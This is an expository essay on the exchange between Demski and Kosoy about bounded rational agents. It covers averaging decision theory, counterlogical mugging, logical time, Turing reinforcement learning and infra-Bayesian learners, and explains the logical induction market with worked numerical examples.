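In the second half of the post, Demski asks how to judge an agent that learns in this way. Since any learner can fail in a single case, he places each decision problem in a sequence of similar ones and asks whether the agent eventually does well. He and Kosoy largely agree about this. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later developed a theory of this kind. It studies agents who face one decision problem after another, including bets on digits of π, and doesn't assume that the agents are logically omniscient.

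Asymptotic decision theory, described in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, was the first major proposal to treat decision problems as sequences. The agent has a finite list of candidate accounts of its environment, each of which gives the reward that any agent would receive in that environment. Before a decision, the agent applies each account to itself and discards those whose predictions don't match the rewards it actually gets. It then picks the remaining account with the highest predicted reward and acts accordingly. If the reward is lower than predicted, that account is less likely to pass the check next time.

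This optimism is safe only because the list is finite. An infinite list could include, for every number *n*, an account in which a button gives *n* electric shocks and then pays out forever. However many shocks the agent had received, the next press would pay out according to one of these accounts, so the agent would keep pressing.

The problems also have to be fair in some sense. If a predictor works out which of two boxes this particular agent will open and puts $1,000 in the other, the agent will do worse than a much simpler one that always opens that other box. A problem of this sort is a counterexample to a theorem in the original paper on asymptotic decision theory, which said that an agent choosing the best-looking strategy from a list would do at least as well as every strategy on it.

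In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, Demski proposed an alternative called averaging decision theory, which also uses a finite list of strategies. Before problem *n*, the agent calculates the average reward that each strategy would have earned on problems 1 to *n* − 1. It keeps its current strategy unless another's average is higher by more than a small margin, ε. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average reward will fall short of the best strategy's by at most ε, provided that each strategy's average converges and early mistakes don't matter forever. This is because the agent stops switching once the averages have settled.

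### A bet on a digit that the agent already knows

The two theories lead to different choices in a thought experiment called counterlogical mugging. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people perfectly, looks up the 10,000th digit of π after the decimal point. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for $100, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

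An agent following asymptotic decision theory refuses to pay, because it considers only the reward from the present decision, and paying costs $100 while refusing costs nothing. Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit couldn't have been odd, so no other possible outcome makes up for the loss.

An agent that follows averaging decision theory looks at how each strategy does over a sequence of digits. The first ten digits after the decimal point are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven of them are odd and three are even, so an agent that always pays when asked would receive $70,000 and hand over $300, an average gain of $6,970 per digit. In the long run about half the digits are even, and the average is

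½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

An agent that always refuses gets nothing, so the theory recommends paying.

But someone had to choose that sequence. If it contained only the even digits of π, an agent that always pays would lose $100 every time, and by the same theory it should refuse. Demski points out that the agent's actual situation would be no different. With these stakes, though, refusing is better only if fewer than about 1% of the digits are odd.

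The choice of sequence matters much more when the stakes are closer in size. *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* describes a version in which Omega asks for $10 or pays $9, depending on the first digit of 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits and begins with a 2. The first digits of many large numbers follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common than large ones and 39.11% of first digits are even. The table shows the average result for an agent that always pays when asked, using three possible sequences for each set of stakes.

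| Cases in the sequence | Share that are even | Omega asks for $100 or pays $10,000 | Omega asks for $10 or pays $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π | 50% | gains $4,950 | loses $0.50 |
| First digits that follow Benford's law | 39.11% | gains about $6,050 | gains $1.57 |
| Even digits only | 100% | loses $100 | loses $10 |

The agent should pay the $10 if it compares its situation with other large numbers, but refuse if it compares it with digits of π. Both comparisons seem reasonable. *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* uses Benford's law because an agent would have bet according to it before knowing the digit.

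*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* observes that, by this argument for paying, an agent that wants to keep to its earlier plans would apparently have to go on paying even when the fact in question had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A reader replied that the problem is not well defined. Few people would pay $100 because they would have received $10,000 if four were odd, but it is hard to say where between that case and the 10,000th digit of π an agent should stop paying.

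### Gallagher's condition

Jack Gallagher, who discussed averaging decision theory with Demski, thought it was cheating. He accepted that we should treat a decision problem as a sequence, but required that the agent "should not know/care what the whole sequence is" when it decides a particular case. Averaging decision theory breaks this condition because the agent calculates its averages from a sequence supplied by its designer, who has therefore told it how to interpret its situation. Demski agrees. The theory replaces the problem of deciding well with the problem of specifying good sequences, which isn't obviously easier and is left to people.

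The same thing can happen in chess. Suppose a player practises with a book of 100 positions, and a bishop sacrifice wins in 90 of them because the compiler collected brilliant sacrifices. In ordinary games, perhaps one such sacrifice in twenty works. If she judges sacrifices by their average success in the book, which depends on the positions the compiler chose, she will make many that fail.

Gallagher's condition allows learning from experience in order. Demski doesn't object to an agent that treats its own history as a training sequence, since the world supplies that history. The condition matters for cases the agent only imagines, because these don't come in any order or with labels marking them as relevant. The agent has to find them and decide which ones resemble its own situation.

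### Logical time

Demski's claim that an agent can find such cases goes back to an earlier post, *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). For example, a chess player might consider moving her bishop, imagine the game that would follow, lose that imagined game after several moves, and leave the bishop where it is. Because her actual move depends on the result of the imagined game, Demski says she is later than that game in "logical time", which orders results by what they depend on.

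He claims that in this order every game is iterated, meaning that the players play it repeatedly. An agent forecasts what will happen in its present situation by looking at similar ones that are small enough to examine, such as the same game between the same players with less time to think. It can treat these simpler versions as earlier rounds, even if it will play only once in physical time.

He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In repeated play, players often do well with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Demski argues that agents who are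 aware of logical time can play tit-for-tat even in a single round, by treating the simpler versions of their encounter as the previous rounds.

Something close to this works for computer programs that can read each other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program design by Caspar Oesterheld. In its simplest form, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it, until one of them, the tenth on average, cooperates outright. All the others copy this, so both players cooperate and get 3 points. A program that always defects would exploit this design only 10% of the time and average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points. Oesterheld proved that games between programs of a more general form of this design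 correspond to repeated games. The 90% chance of a further simulation corresponds to the chance of another round.

The proof covers only programs of a particular design that know each other's code, so it leaves out many games. In a comment on Demski's post, dranorter asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. If two players look back at different sets of imagined rounds, neither is copying moves that the other would recognise.

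Calling a game iterated also doesn't settle how to play it. Demski notes that by the folk theorem, a result in game theory, almost any outcome can be stable in repeated play, including nearly constant defection. Being later in logical time isn't always an advantage either. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. A driver who has correctly predicted that the other will go straight has to swerve, so he might have done better if the other driver had predicted him instead. Demski calls logical time an aid to intuition that readers shouldn't take too seriously, and he doesn't want anyone to define it formally.

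The claim is simpler in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The earlier rounds are practice games, and an agent that understands the rules should be able to play them in thought without a designer setting up a training programme.

### Which imagined cases resemble the real one

The analogy between prediction and calculation is weakest here. An agent that predicts gets its examples from the world. The man at the club has the same habits when he plays other members as when he plays the woman, so watching him is likely to help her. But when an agent makes up its own cases, nothing guarantees that they will be relevant to its task. A month of puzzles about prime numbers may not improve her chess. And if her friend explained a rule wrongly, every game she imagines will repeat the mistake until a real opponent corrects her. Demski grants that an agent needs a lot of ordinary experience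 to know enough about its situation.

Cases from the right game can mislead too, as the random games of counters did. Small versions of a problem can also mislead, although Demski's account of logical time relies on them. With one, two or three counters on the table, the player to move always wins. Anyone who generalised from these cases would wrongly expect the player to move to win from a pile of four.

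Demski says that the agent must work out for itself which cases are relevant, but he doesn't say how. The agent could test the results of practice in real play. But if one way of practising leads to wins in 60% of games and another in 50%, it takes at least a hundred games to be reasonably confident of the difference, which uses up the experience the agent was trying to save. The agent could also use proof. The woman's proof about multiples of four shows that 20 counters and 2,000 counters are the same problem for her purposes. But this requires formal deduction, which the rest of Demski's argument doesn't need, and few chess positions allow a similar proof.

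An agent may not need to match cases so closely. Finzi and colleagues regard a trained network as a program whose parts do particular jobs, such as detecting that a pattern from earlier in a text has started again. A part that developed on one kind of data can be useful on data that look unrelated. Practice on made-up puzzles could therefore help by building parts that many tasks can use. Finzi and colleagues add that this isn't guaranteed for any specific task, so experiments are needed to find out whether the practice transfers.

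### Which agents need to learn this way

Demski's argument gives some reason to expect that the agents that training is likely to produce will learn from computations, though he has no theorem showing that every agent of limited size and speed must do so. If practising in thought improves results, a training process that selects for good results should also select for agents that practise this way. This pressure should be strong where experience is scarce, computing power is plentiful and the agent knows the rules well enough to imagine realistic cases. In a video game that a computer can run thousands of times faster than a person could play it, the pressure should be weak, because the agent can play more instead.

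Nothing in the post shows that an agent also needs formal deduction, although counterlogical mugging does bring in probabilities for mathematical facts.

Demski's other conclusion, that the theory of rational agency is missing something, doesn't depend on how common such agents turn out to be. The theory starts from a finished prior, so it can't describe how the woman improved hers on the train journey. This answers the objection that, if the benefit is only a better prior over strategies, the theory already has a place for it because every learner in the theory has a prior.

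## Kosoy's objections and a learner connected to a computer

Kosoy replied to Demski in the comments on his post. She did not object to agents that make up mathematical puzzles for themselves, but she asked him to say precisely what advantage the puzzles would give them. She also proposed a learner that would get much of what Demski wanted without formal deduction.

### What an agent achieves and what happens inside it

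Kosoy thinks a theory of agents should start from what an agent achieves. She argues that we can only guess how intelligent agents work inside, but we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, since we had some reason to study them in the first place. She therefore begins with a requirement, usually a regret bound, and looks for an algorithm that provably meets it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside summary of her work, calls this a "desiderata-first approach". The more popular approach is to start with a promising algorithm and try to make it safe.

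By this standard, a chess program that quickly learns to win is a good learner whether it imagines games, predicts replies or keeps a tally of openings. Kosoy also objected to Demski's remark that "learning-theoretic agents" don't get things right on the first try. Learning theory covers agents in general, so if it proves that no agent can have some property, an agent that uses logic can't have it either. She wanted Demski to state the benefit of thinking as a requirement that some agent could meet before he used it to justify an algorithm.

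Demski replied that he had been talking about requirements too, though not very concretely. He wanted to know, for example, how a standard of rationality could reflect the fact that a single game between agents who know each other's code resembles a repeated game. He suggested that Kosoy already knew what kind of regret she wanted to minimise, while he was still looking for a kind that captured what he was trying to understand. Kosoy disagreed, saying that she did both and that refining the definition of regret was important.

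### Whether logic raises reward

Kosoy thinks Demski's comparison of calculation with prediction is weak, because learning theory already explains how prediction helps an agent earn reward. The algorithms she uses to prove regret bounds rely on posterior sampling, which is model-based, although the bounds are stated only in terms of reward and might seem to favour model-free learning. In posterior sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. A chess player who is 87% sure that a stranger is a beginner would prepare for a beginner with probability 87% and for an experienced player otherwise, then revise her probabilities after the game. The agent's predictions matter because they determine these probabilities, and the theorem bounds the reward it loses by acting on them.

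Kosoy knew of no similar model for logic. She was not convinced that it had a meaningful connection to earning reward, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong.

Demski answered that Kosoy also had to build something into the theory, because Bayesian regret is an average over a prior, and a prior already consists of models. He likewise has to bring in logic to define some of the kinds of regret that interest him. In counterlogical mugging, for instance, an agent's average result depends on a sequence of mathematical facts. This explains why he wants logic in the theory, but it doesn't supply the model Kosoy asked for. The theorems about trading examples for computing time come closer, but they don't show that a learner gets better at reasoning by practising.

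### Where the rules of chess come from

Demski had said he didn't want a designer to set up a training programme for each problem. Kosoy objected that an agent without training data could never find out the rules of chess. She agreed that computing time is sometimes a tighter limit than experience. But she worried that a decision problem with no history of learning may be a poor starting point for a theory, or may not make sense at all. An agent that meets Omega, for example, must somehow have learned that Omega predicts perfectly and keeps its promises.

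Demski was thinking of an agent with some training, enough to work out the rules, perhaps from indirect information and without ever playing, but not enough to learn to play well. Such an agent would already have to know a lot about the world to understand a person's explanation. The woman on the train fits this description, because years of experience with language let her understand her friend in a few minutes but didn't teach her where to put her knights. Demski and Kosoy hardly disagree on this point, since both think the rules have to come from physical samples.

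### Programs too long to run

Demski wanted his agent to consider any program, including programs that never finish. Kosoy pointed out that an agent can run a program only for a limited time, and guessed that Demski wanted logic so that the agent could prove theorems about what it couldn't run. She didn't think this would let an agent with a realistic amount of computing do anything that a simpler method without logic couldn't.

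Demski replied that proofs about such programs might be useful, but that his argument didn't depend on them. His agent would test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then use the successful ones to reason about programs it can't run.

Suppose a program starts with 1, multiplies by 7 a total of 10¹⁰⁰ times and prints the last digit of the result. No computer could finish this. But an agent can run shorter versions and find that the last digits go 7, 9, 3, 1, 7, 9, 3, 1. It guesses that they repeat every four steps and checks the guess on a few hundred more. Since 10¹⁰⁰ is a multiple of four, it predicts that the long program would print a 1. The prediction is correct, although the agent hasn't proved it. The agent may also have learned to look for cycles in other programs, which is closer to the general skill Demski had in mind.

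Kosoy said this idea had merit, but she saw no need to study it with formal logic because she thought her own proposal could deal with it.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Her proposal relies on incomplete models. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, while an incomplete model describes some regularities and leaves the rest unspecified. "The man at the club always castles in his first ten moves" is an incomplete model. It rules out many games but doesn't specify how likely the others are. Mathematically, an incomplete model is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses sets that also contain every mixture of their members, and calls them credal sets.

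Kosoy's agents deal with the missing probabilities by choosing the action whose worst case is best, a rule known as maximin. Suppose a chess player knows that one opening will win between 55% and 70% of her games against this man, and that another will win between 40% and 90%. She picks the first, because its worst case is 55% rather than 40%, and can expect at least 550 wins in 1,000 games. The regret of a learner who starts without this knowledge is the number of wins by which she falls short of 550. If she wins 530, her regret is 20, and if the man plays badly and she wins 650, it is −100. This standard is easier to meet than the usual one, which compares her with someone who knew exactly how often each opening would win.

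In return, the agent needs only some true regularities among its hypotheses, not a complete and true description of its environment. This suits calculation well, because an agent can learn that two particular programs always give the same output, even though no agent can have a complete account of what every program does.

Kosoy and Demski both credit logical induction with drawing them towards partial models, but Kosoy did not consider logic the important part of it. She and Alex Appel later developed the maximin approach into a general theory called infra-Bayesianism.

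### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy called her proposal Turing reinforcement learning, because it connects a learner to a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. She described it as half-baked. It works as follows:

1. Besides its ordinary actions, the agent can ask the computer to run any program for a limited time. It then observes the output, if there is one.
2. The agent's prior already expects consistent answers, so the agent doesn't have to learn that a program which printed 7 yesterday will print 7 today. The designer can build in some further facts about how programs behave, but nothing nearly as strong as the ability to prove theorems from the axioms of arithmetic, which would make the agent far too slow.
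3. The agent's hypotheses can refer to programs. One of them might be that the man at the club plays whatever move a certain program prints. The agent can consider this hypothesis without knowing what the program will print.
4. The agent learns from the world and from the computer, and decides which programs are worth running and when.

This turns logical uncertainty into uncertainty about an observation: what will appear on the computer's screen. It also lets the agent decide how to use its computing time. In the usual theory, the designer fixes this in advance by choosing which hypotheses to include in the prior. Kosoy's agent could run a program for an hour before an important decision and skip it before a trivial one.

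### A slow program and a fast one

Kosoy gave an example of how such an agent could learn by reasoning before it observes. In her example, a short but slow program describes the world, and a long but fast program always gives the same results as the short one. She gave no figures, so the ones below are illustrative and assume that each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates.

| | Slow program | Fast program |
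|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 200 bits |
| Possible programs of this length | about 1 million | about 10⁶⁰ |
| Observations needed to single it out | 20 | 200 |
| Time to make one prediction | 1 hour | 1 second |

Suppose the agent must make one decision a month, has one minute to make it, and gets one observation each time. After 20 months it has identified the slow program, but it can't use it, because a prediction takes an hour. Identifying the fast program from observations of the world alone would take 200 months, or more than 16 years.

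However, the agent's computer is idle for most of the month, so the agent can use it to test the claim that the two programs always agree, by running both on the same inputs. The claim takes about 220 bits to state, since it has to specify both programs, so by the same rough estimate the agent needs about 220 comparisons to test it. At an hour each, they take a little over nine days. After 20 months, the agent knows that the slow program describes the world and that the fast one agrees with it. It can then do as well as if it had learned the fast program directly, which would have taken 15 years longer.

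In chess, the slow program would search every line of play to the end, and the fast one would be a large store of patterns. The rules, which a friend can explain in a few minutes, are enough to specify the search. The player can then build up the store by analysing positions at home.

Kosoy hoped to turn this example into a general guarantee. For any hypothesis *H* about the physical world and any purely mathematical hypothesis *M*, the agent should learn to exploit the two together if it has enough physical samples for the complexity of *H* and enough mathematical samples (results of calculations) for the complexity of *M*. This would make precise Demski's claim that once an agent understands the rules of chess, thinking time should limit how well it plays. It would also give Kosoy a way to tell which calculations are relevant. A fact about prime numbers could be a true *M*, but it wouldn't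 help a chess player, because adding it to what she knows about chess doesn't raise the reward she can count on.

The sample count in the example leaves out the computation needed to find the right hypothesis. Even if 220 comparisons contain enough information to single out the fast program, no agent can check 10⁶⁰ candidates against them. The guarantee is therefore useful only for kinds of programs that a learner can identify without trying every candidate.

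Kosoy's 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, suggests starting with finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. One returns the automaton's response to a given input, and the other checks a guess and returns a counterexample if the guess is wrong. The number of queries grows only as a power of the number of states.

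The counter game shows how this could work. A four-state automaton that moves one step around a circle for each counter can determine whether a pile loses. The agent can find the result for any small pile by running a program. If it answers a series of questions using its current guess, each wrong answer serves as a counterexample, so nobody has to supply one. A small automaton probably can't play chess well.

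### Agents that read each other's code

Kosoy also considered games between agents who can read each other's source code. Having the agents try to prove theorems about each other seemed poorly motivated to her. She would instead study a population of learning agents, repeatedly pairing them up for single games and showing each agent its opponent's code. Over many games, the agents could learn from experience how to reason about code.

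She then described a game that builds repetition into a single encounter:

1. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code.
2. Both programs run at the same time, and each must have an answer ready at every moment.
3. At each step there is a small fixed chance that the run ends.
4. When it ends, the current answers are the players' moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can play a version of tit-for-tat. It sets its answer to "cooperate" and starts simulating the other program. As soon as the simulation produces answers, the first program copies them. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, and so on, but they never get stuck because each has an answer from the start.

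Kosoy notes that two tit-for-tat programs are in equilibrium only if the run is likely to last long enough. Suppose that the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step, and that a simulation takes five steps to produce an answer. With the earlier payoffs, two tit-for-tat programs get 3 points each. A program that always defects gets 5 points if the run ends within the first five steps, a chance of about 5%, and 1 point otherwise. It averages about 1.2 points, so it does worse than tit-for-tat. If the chance of ending were 50% per step, the defector would average about 4.9 points, and the two tit-for-tat programs would no longer be in equilibrium.

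Oesterheld's design, described earlier, has a similar random stop inside the program, while Kosoy's game puts it in the rules. Putting it in the rules gives both players the same clock, so they can't look back at different sets of imagined rounds, which was a difficulty for Demski's logical time. However, real encounters rarely have a shared clock.

Repetition also allows bad outcomes to be stable, as Demski had noted. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests a way around this for ordinary repeated games, in which players usually choose the better strategies but sometimes choose others. Over 100 rounds against an opponent who always defects, always defecting earns 100 points and tit-for-tat earns 99. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 104 points and tit-for-tat earns 300. If only 1% of opponents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat averages about 101 points and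 always defecting averages about 100. Because tit-for-tat earns only one point less than defecting when everyone else defects, some players will try it, and constant defection stops being stable. Kosoy conjectures that a similar argument leads to efficient outcomes in any repeated game, if the players' strategies are simple machines with enough states.

Incomplete models matter here because learners have trouble modelling each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might be using. A method that learns to do well against every strategy on a list may not be on that list, so Bob's list may not contain the method Alice uses. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open despite recent progress. With incomplete models, Bob can learn some regularities in Alice's play without having her whole strategy among his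 hypotheses. In games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each can treat the other as the worst case. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, two such learners will converge to an equilibrium if their hypotheses include suitable models of the game.

### From Turing reinforcement learning to metacognitive agents

Kosoy had published her learning-theoretic agenda, a plan for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in 2018. She hopes the theory will make it possible to prove that an AI system pursues its users' goals. A reader objected at the time that people avoid disasters such as nuclear war by thinking, not just by learning. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. Her definition doesn't limit how much the agent thinks.

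The computer-connected learner became part of this agenda. By the 2023 status report, Kosoy was calling it a metacognitive agent, because "reinforcement learning" usually implies an environment without traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. In one of her examples, one button sends you to heaven and another to hell, and you can only find out which is which by pressing one.

Traps give an agent another reason to learn from computations, because running a program rarely does irreversible harm. A player who loses her queen in an imagined game can start again. An agent that survives long enough can therefore learn most of the facts about computations that it needs, and use them to avoid irreversible mistakes in the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes exceptions, such as a program that exploits a flaw in the hardware it runs on.

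The report also explains why Kosoy did not adopt logical induction. Logical induction's guarantees concern beliefs, while she wants guarantees about achieving goals. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the method does not account for how much computation is required. It also does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

In later notes, Kosoy describes a standard of performance between ignorance and logical omniscience. Suppose an agent earns $1 each time it correctly answers whether a program will print a 1. If we ignore everything the agent could calculate, we can expect only the 50 cents per question that it would earn on average by guessing at random. If we assume logical omniscience, we require $1 every time, even for programs that would run longer than the age of the universe. Under Kosoy's standard, we require $1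 when the answer follows from regularities that the agent can learn and programs that it can run. She argues that this standard is stricter than ordinary infra-Bayesian bounds but still feasible.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a framework that builds on metacognitive agents, a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations. The framework defines which programs the universe is running, and the agent is one of these programs, with no privileged place. Most theories of agents instead describe the world in terms of what the agent will observe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that physics is not simple in those terms, since equations for the colours at each point on a person's retina would be very complicated even though the laws that govern particles are simple.

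The framework's agents can't place a negative value on a program being run. For example, they couldn't object to a simulation of someone in pain. Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the framework, and has since outlined a possible solution.

### What has been proved

The theorems so far are about incomplete models, and their agents have no access to a computer. Most concern bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same options. In her master's thesis, Kosoy analysed a version in which each hypothesis only partly describes the results of each option. For a large class of these problems, she found a learner whose regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*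 (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the analysis to a much more general class of decision problems.

These results did not show that the learner could do its calculations in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak proved that it can in a special case, where the options and outcomes are points in a ball and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting an option with its average outcome. The simplest version of their method works in blocks of rounds:

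1. For each option, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it considers possible. The set starts out small, so the worst case in it tends to look better than it is.
2. The learner picks the option with the best worst case and plays it for a whole block.
3. It averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set, it enlarges the set to include it.

In each block, the learner either gets about as much reward as it expected or finds out that its set was too small. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times, which keeps the regret low. The learner may never identify the true hypothesis, but it doesn't have to, because it can ignore possibilities that never come up.

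Over a million rounds, this simple version has a regret of about 10,000, again ignoring constant factors. A better version reduces this to about 1,000, and no learner can do much better. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no fast method can solve them unless P equals NP. The fast learner therefore covers only a narrow class of problems, and nothing suggests that regularities among programs usually take the form of linear equations.

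*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent handles only simple problems in which its situation is the same in every round. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learners in an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached. It also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a further $1,000 untouched. These experiments test the maximin rule, not whether an agent benefits from running programs in its spare time.

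Nobody has yet proved the guarantee about physical and mathematical samples that Kosoy hoped for in 2019. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but that "an in-depth analysis is still pending". In her notes, she also formally defines an agent that uses its discoveries to improve its own learning, and conjectures that mathematics always has more structure for such an agent to discover. She thinks this is very probably true but hasn't proved it.

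### What they still disagree about

Kosoy and Demski agree that an agent can benefit from seeing the results of calculations, and that a theory should explain this. Kosoy has also moved towards some of Demski's interests. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, she lists logical uncertainty and symbolic reasoning among the things that metacognitive agents could explain.

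Demski and Kosoy disagree about whether the standard for judging an agent should include logic. Demski wants to understand things that people seem to do easily, such as estimating how likely an unproved statement of arithmetic is to be true. He values logical induction because it showed him what doing this well could mean, though he accepts that it needs far too much computing to be how people do it. He also cares whether it helps an agent earn more reward, but he considers that a separate question. Kosoy starts with reward and sees no reason to include logic in the theory until someone shows how it helps an agent earn more.

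The chess player puts the chance that her bishop sacrifice forces mate at 80%. Demski would like a theory that explains what makes 80% a good estimate, even if the player never makes the move. For Kosoy, the estimate matters only if it leads the player to choose better moves.

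## Theorems about reasoners that cannot compute everything

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for estimates like the chess player's 80%. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet. The reasoner is a logical inductor if nobody using a quick method of betting could make unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited sum.

This weakens the usual betting test, which a limited reasoner fails whenever a bookmaker has finished a calculation that she hasn't. The new test allows a few such losses, but she must not keep losing forever to a bettor who exploits the same weakness.

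### Probabilities as prices

The market works as follows:

1. Every mathematical statement has a share, which pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy and sell at that price. A price of 80 cents means a probability of 80%.
3. A slow process adds statements to a list of established truths. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
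4. Traders look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. The time a trader takes on day *n* may grow only as a power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

A trader's wealth depends partly on shares in statements that nobody has settled yet. To value them, we consider every way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the list so far. The trader exploits the market if his possible wealth has a lower limit but no upper limit.

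Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement appears on the list on day 10, he has risked at most $5 by then and makes a guaranteed 50 cents on every later share, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can profit without knowing what the statements mean. Suppose "the bishop sacrifice forces mate" costs 70 cents and "the bishop sacrifice does not force mate" costs 20 cents. A trader who knows nothing about chess can buy one share of each for 90 cents and gain 10 cents, because one of them must pay $1.

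Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can set prices that no such trader exploits. Each day, the program combines the orders of a growing list of traders with limited budgets into the orders of one big trader. It then searches for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the big trader could too, so none of them can.

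The search always succeeds because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. If traders could buy the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, they would trade at every price. Because they have to move gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

### A trader who bets on sevens

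Suppose the market sets a price of 5 cents on "the *n*th digit of π after the decimal point is a 7" for every *n*. A trader buys one share for each digit, in order.

| Digits so far | Sevens | Trader has paid | Trader has received | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | $0.60 | $0 | −$0.60 |
| 50 | 4 | $2.50 | $4 | +$1.50 |
| 100 | 8 | $5 | $8 | +$3 |
| 1,000 | 95 | $50 | $95 | +$45 |

If about a tenth of the later digits are also sevens, his profits will grow without limit. If the price were 15 cents, he could sell instead and gain $55 over the first 1,000 digits. Only a price of about 10 cents protects the market from both strategies in the long run.

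For the *n*th digit itself, the market can eventually do better than 10%, because traders have enough time on day *n* to calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits whose positions grow so fast that no trader can calculate them in time. The trader might then buy thousands of shares before learning whether any of them pays. Nobody has proved that any of those digits is a 7, so his possible losses would have no limit. To limit them, he never holds more than one unsettled share at a time.

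The amount he buys also has to change gradually with the price. If he aims to profit from prices at least 2 cents too low, he can buy a whole share at 8 cents or less, half a share at 8.5 cents and nothing at 9 cents or more. He still gains on average whenever he buys, so his profits would grow without limit if the price kept returning to 8 cents.

The argument assumes that no quick method can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be sevens. If one existed, a trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect it. Therefore, 10% is the best estimate for reasoners with this much time, even though every digit has a definite value.

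### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

The market can also learn which statements are true long before anyone can check them. Suppose a computer can quickly list true statements but takes much longer to prove them. The first takes one day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100 days and so on, so the tenth takes a billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any quickly generated list of theorems, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs take.

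One example is a program that always prints 0, 1 or 2 but whose running time grows rapidly. There may be no general proof that it never prints anything else. The market still comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the output being one of these numbers for each new input, before the program has finished running. This is the kind of learning that Demski wanted for programs too long to run.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and then buy the next share that was too cheap. He would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than one share at risk. His waits might last billions of days, but his profits would still grow without limit, and the test doesn't depend on how fast they grow. For the same reason, the theorem puts no limit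 on how long the market takes to learn the pattern.

The market's prices also come to reflect relationships between statements. If a computation must give exactly one of three outputs, the prices of the three come to add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which it will be. For a quickly generated list of programs that all finish, the prices of claims that they finish become high. If the programs never finish, claims that they will finish within even a very long time come to have low prices. An agent with such beliefs could use Demski's wider range of puzzles without a test that tells in advance which programs finish.

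Another theorem gives a meaning to a probability of 80%. Suppose every statement on a quickly generated list can be proved or disproved, and the market prices infinitely many of them near 80 cents. If the proportion of true statements among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to a value near 80%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

None of this shows whether 80% is a good estimate for the sacrifice in front of the chess player. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a reasoner could misjudge all of them for longer than the age of the universe and still meet the standard, provided she eventually corrected herself.

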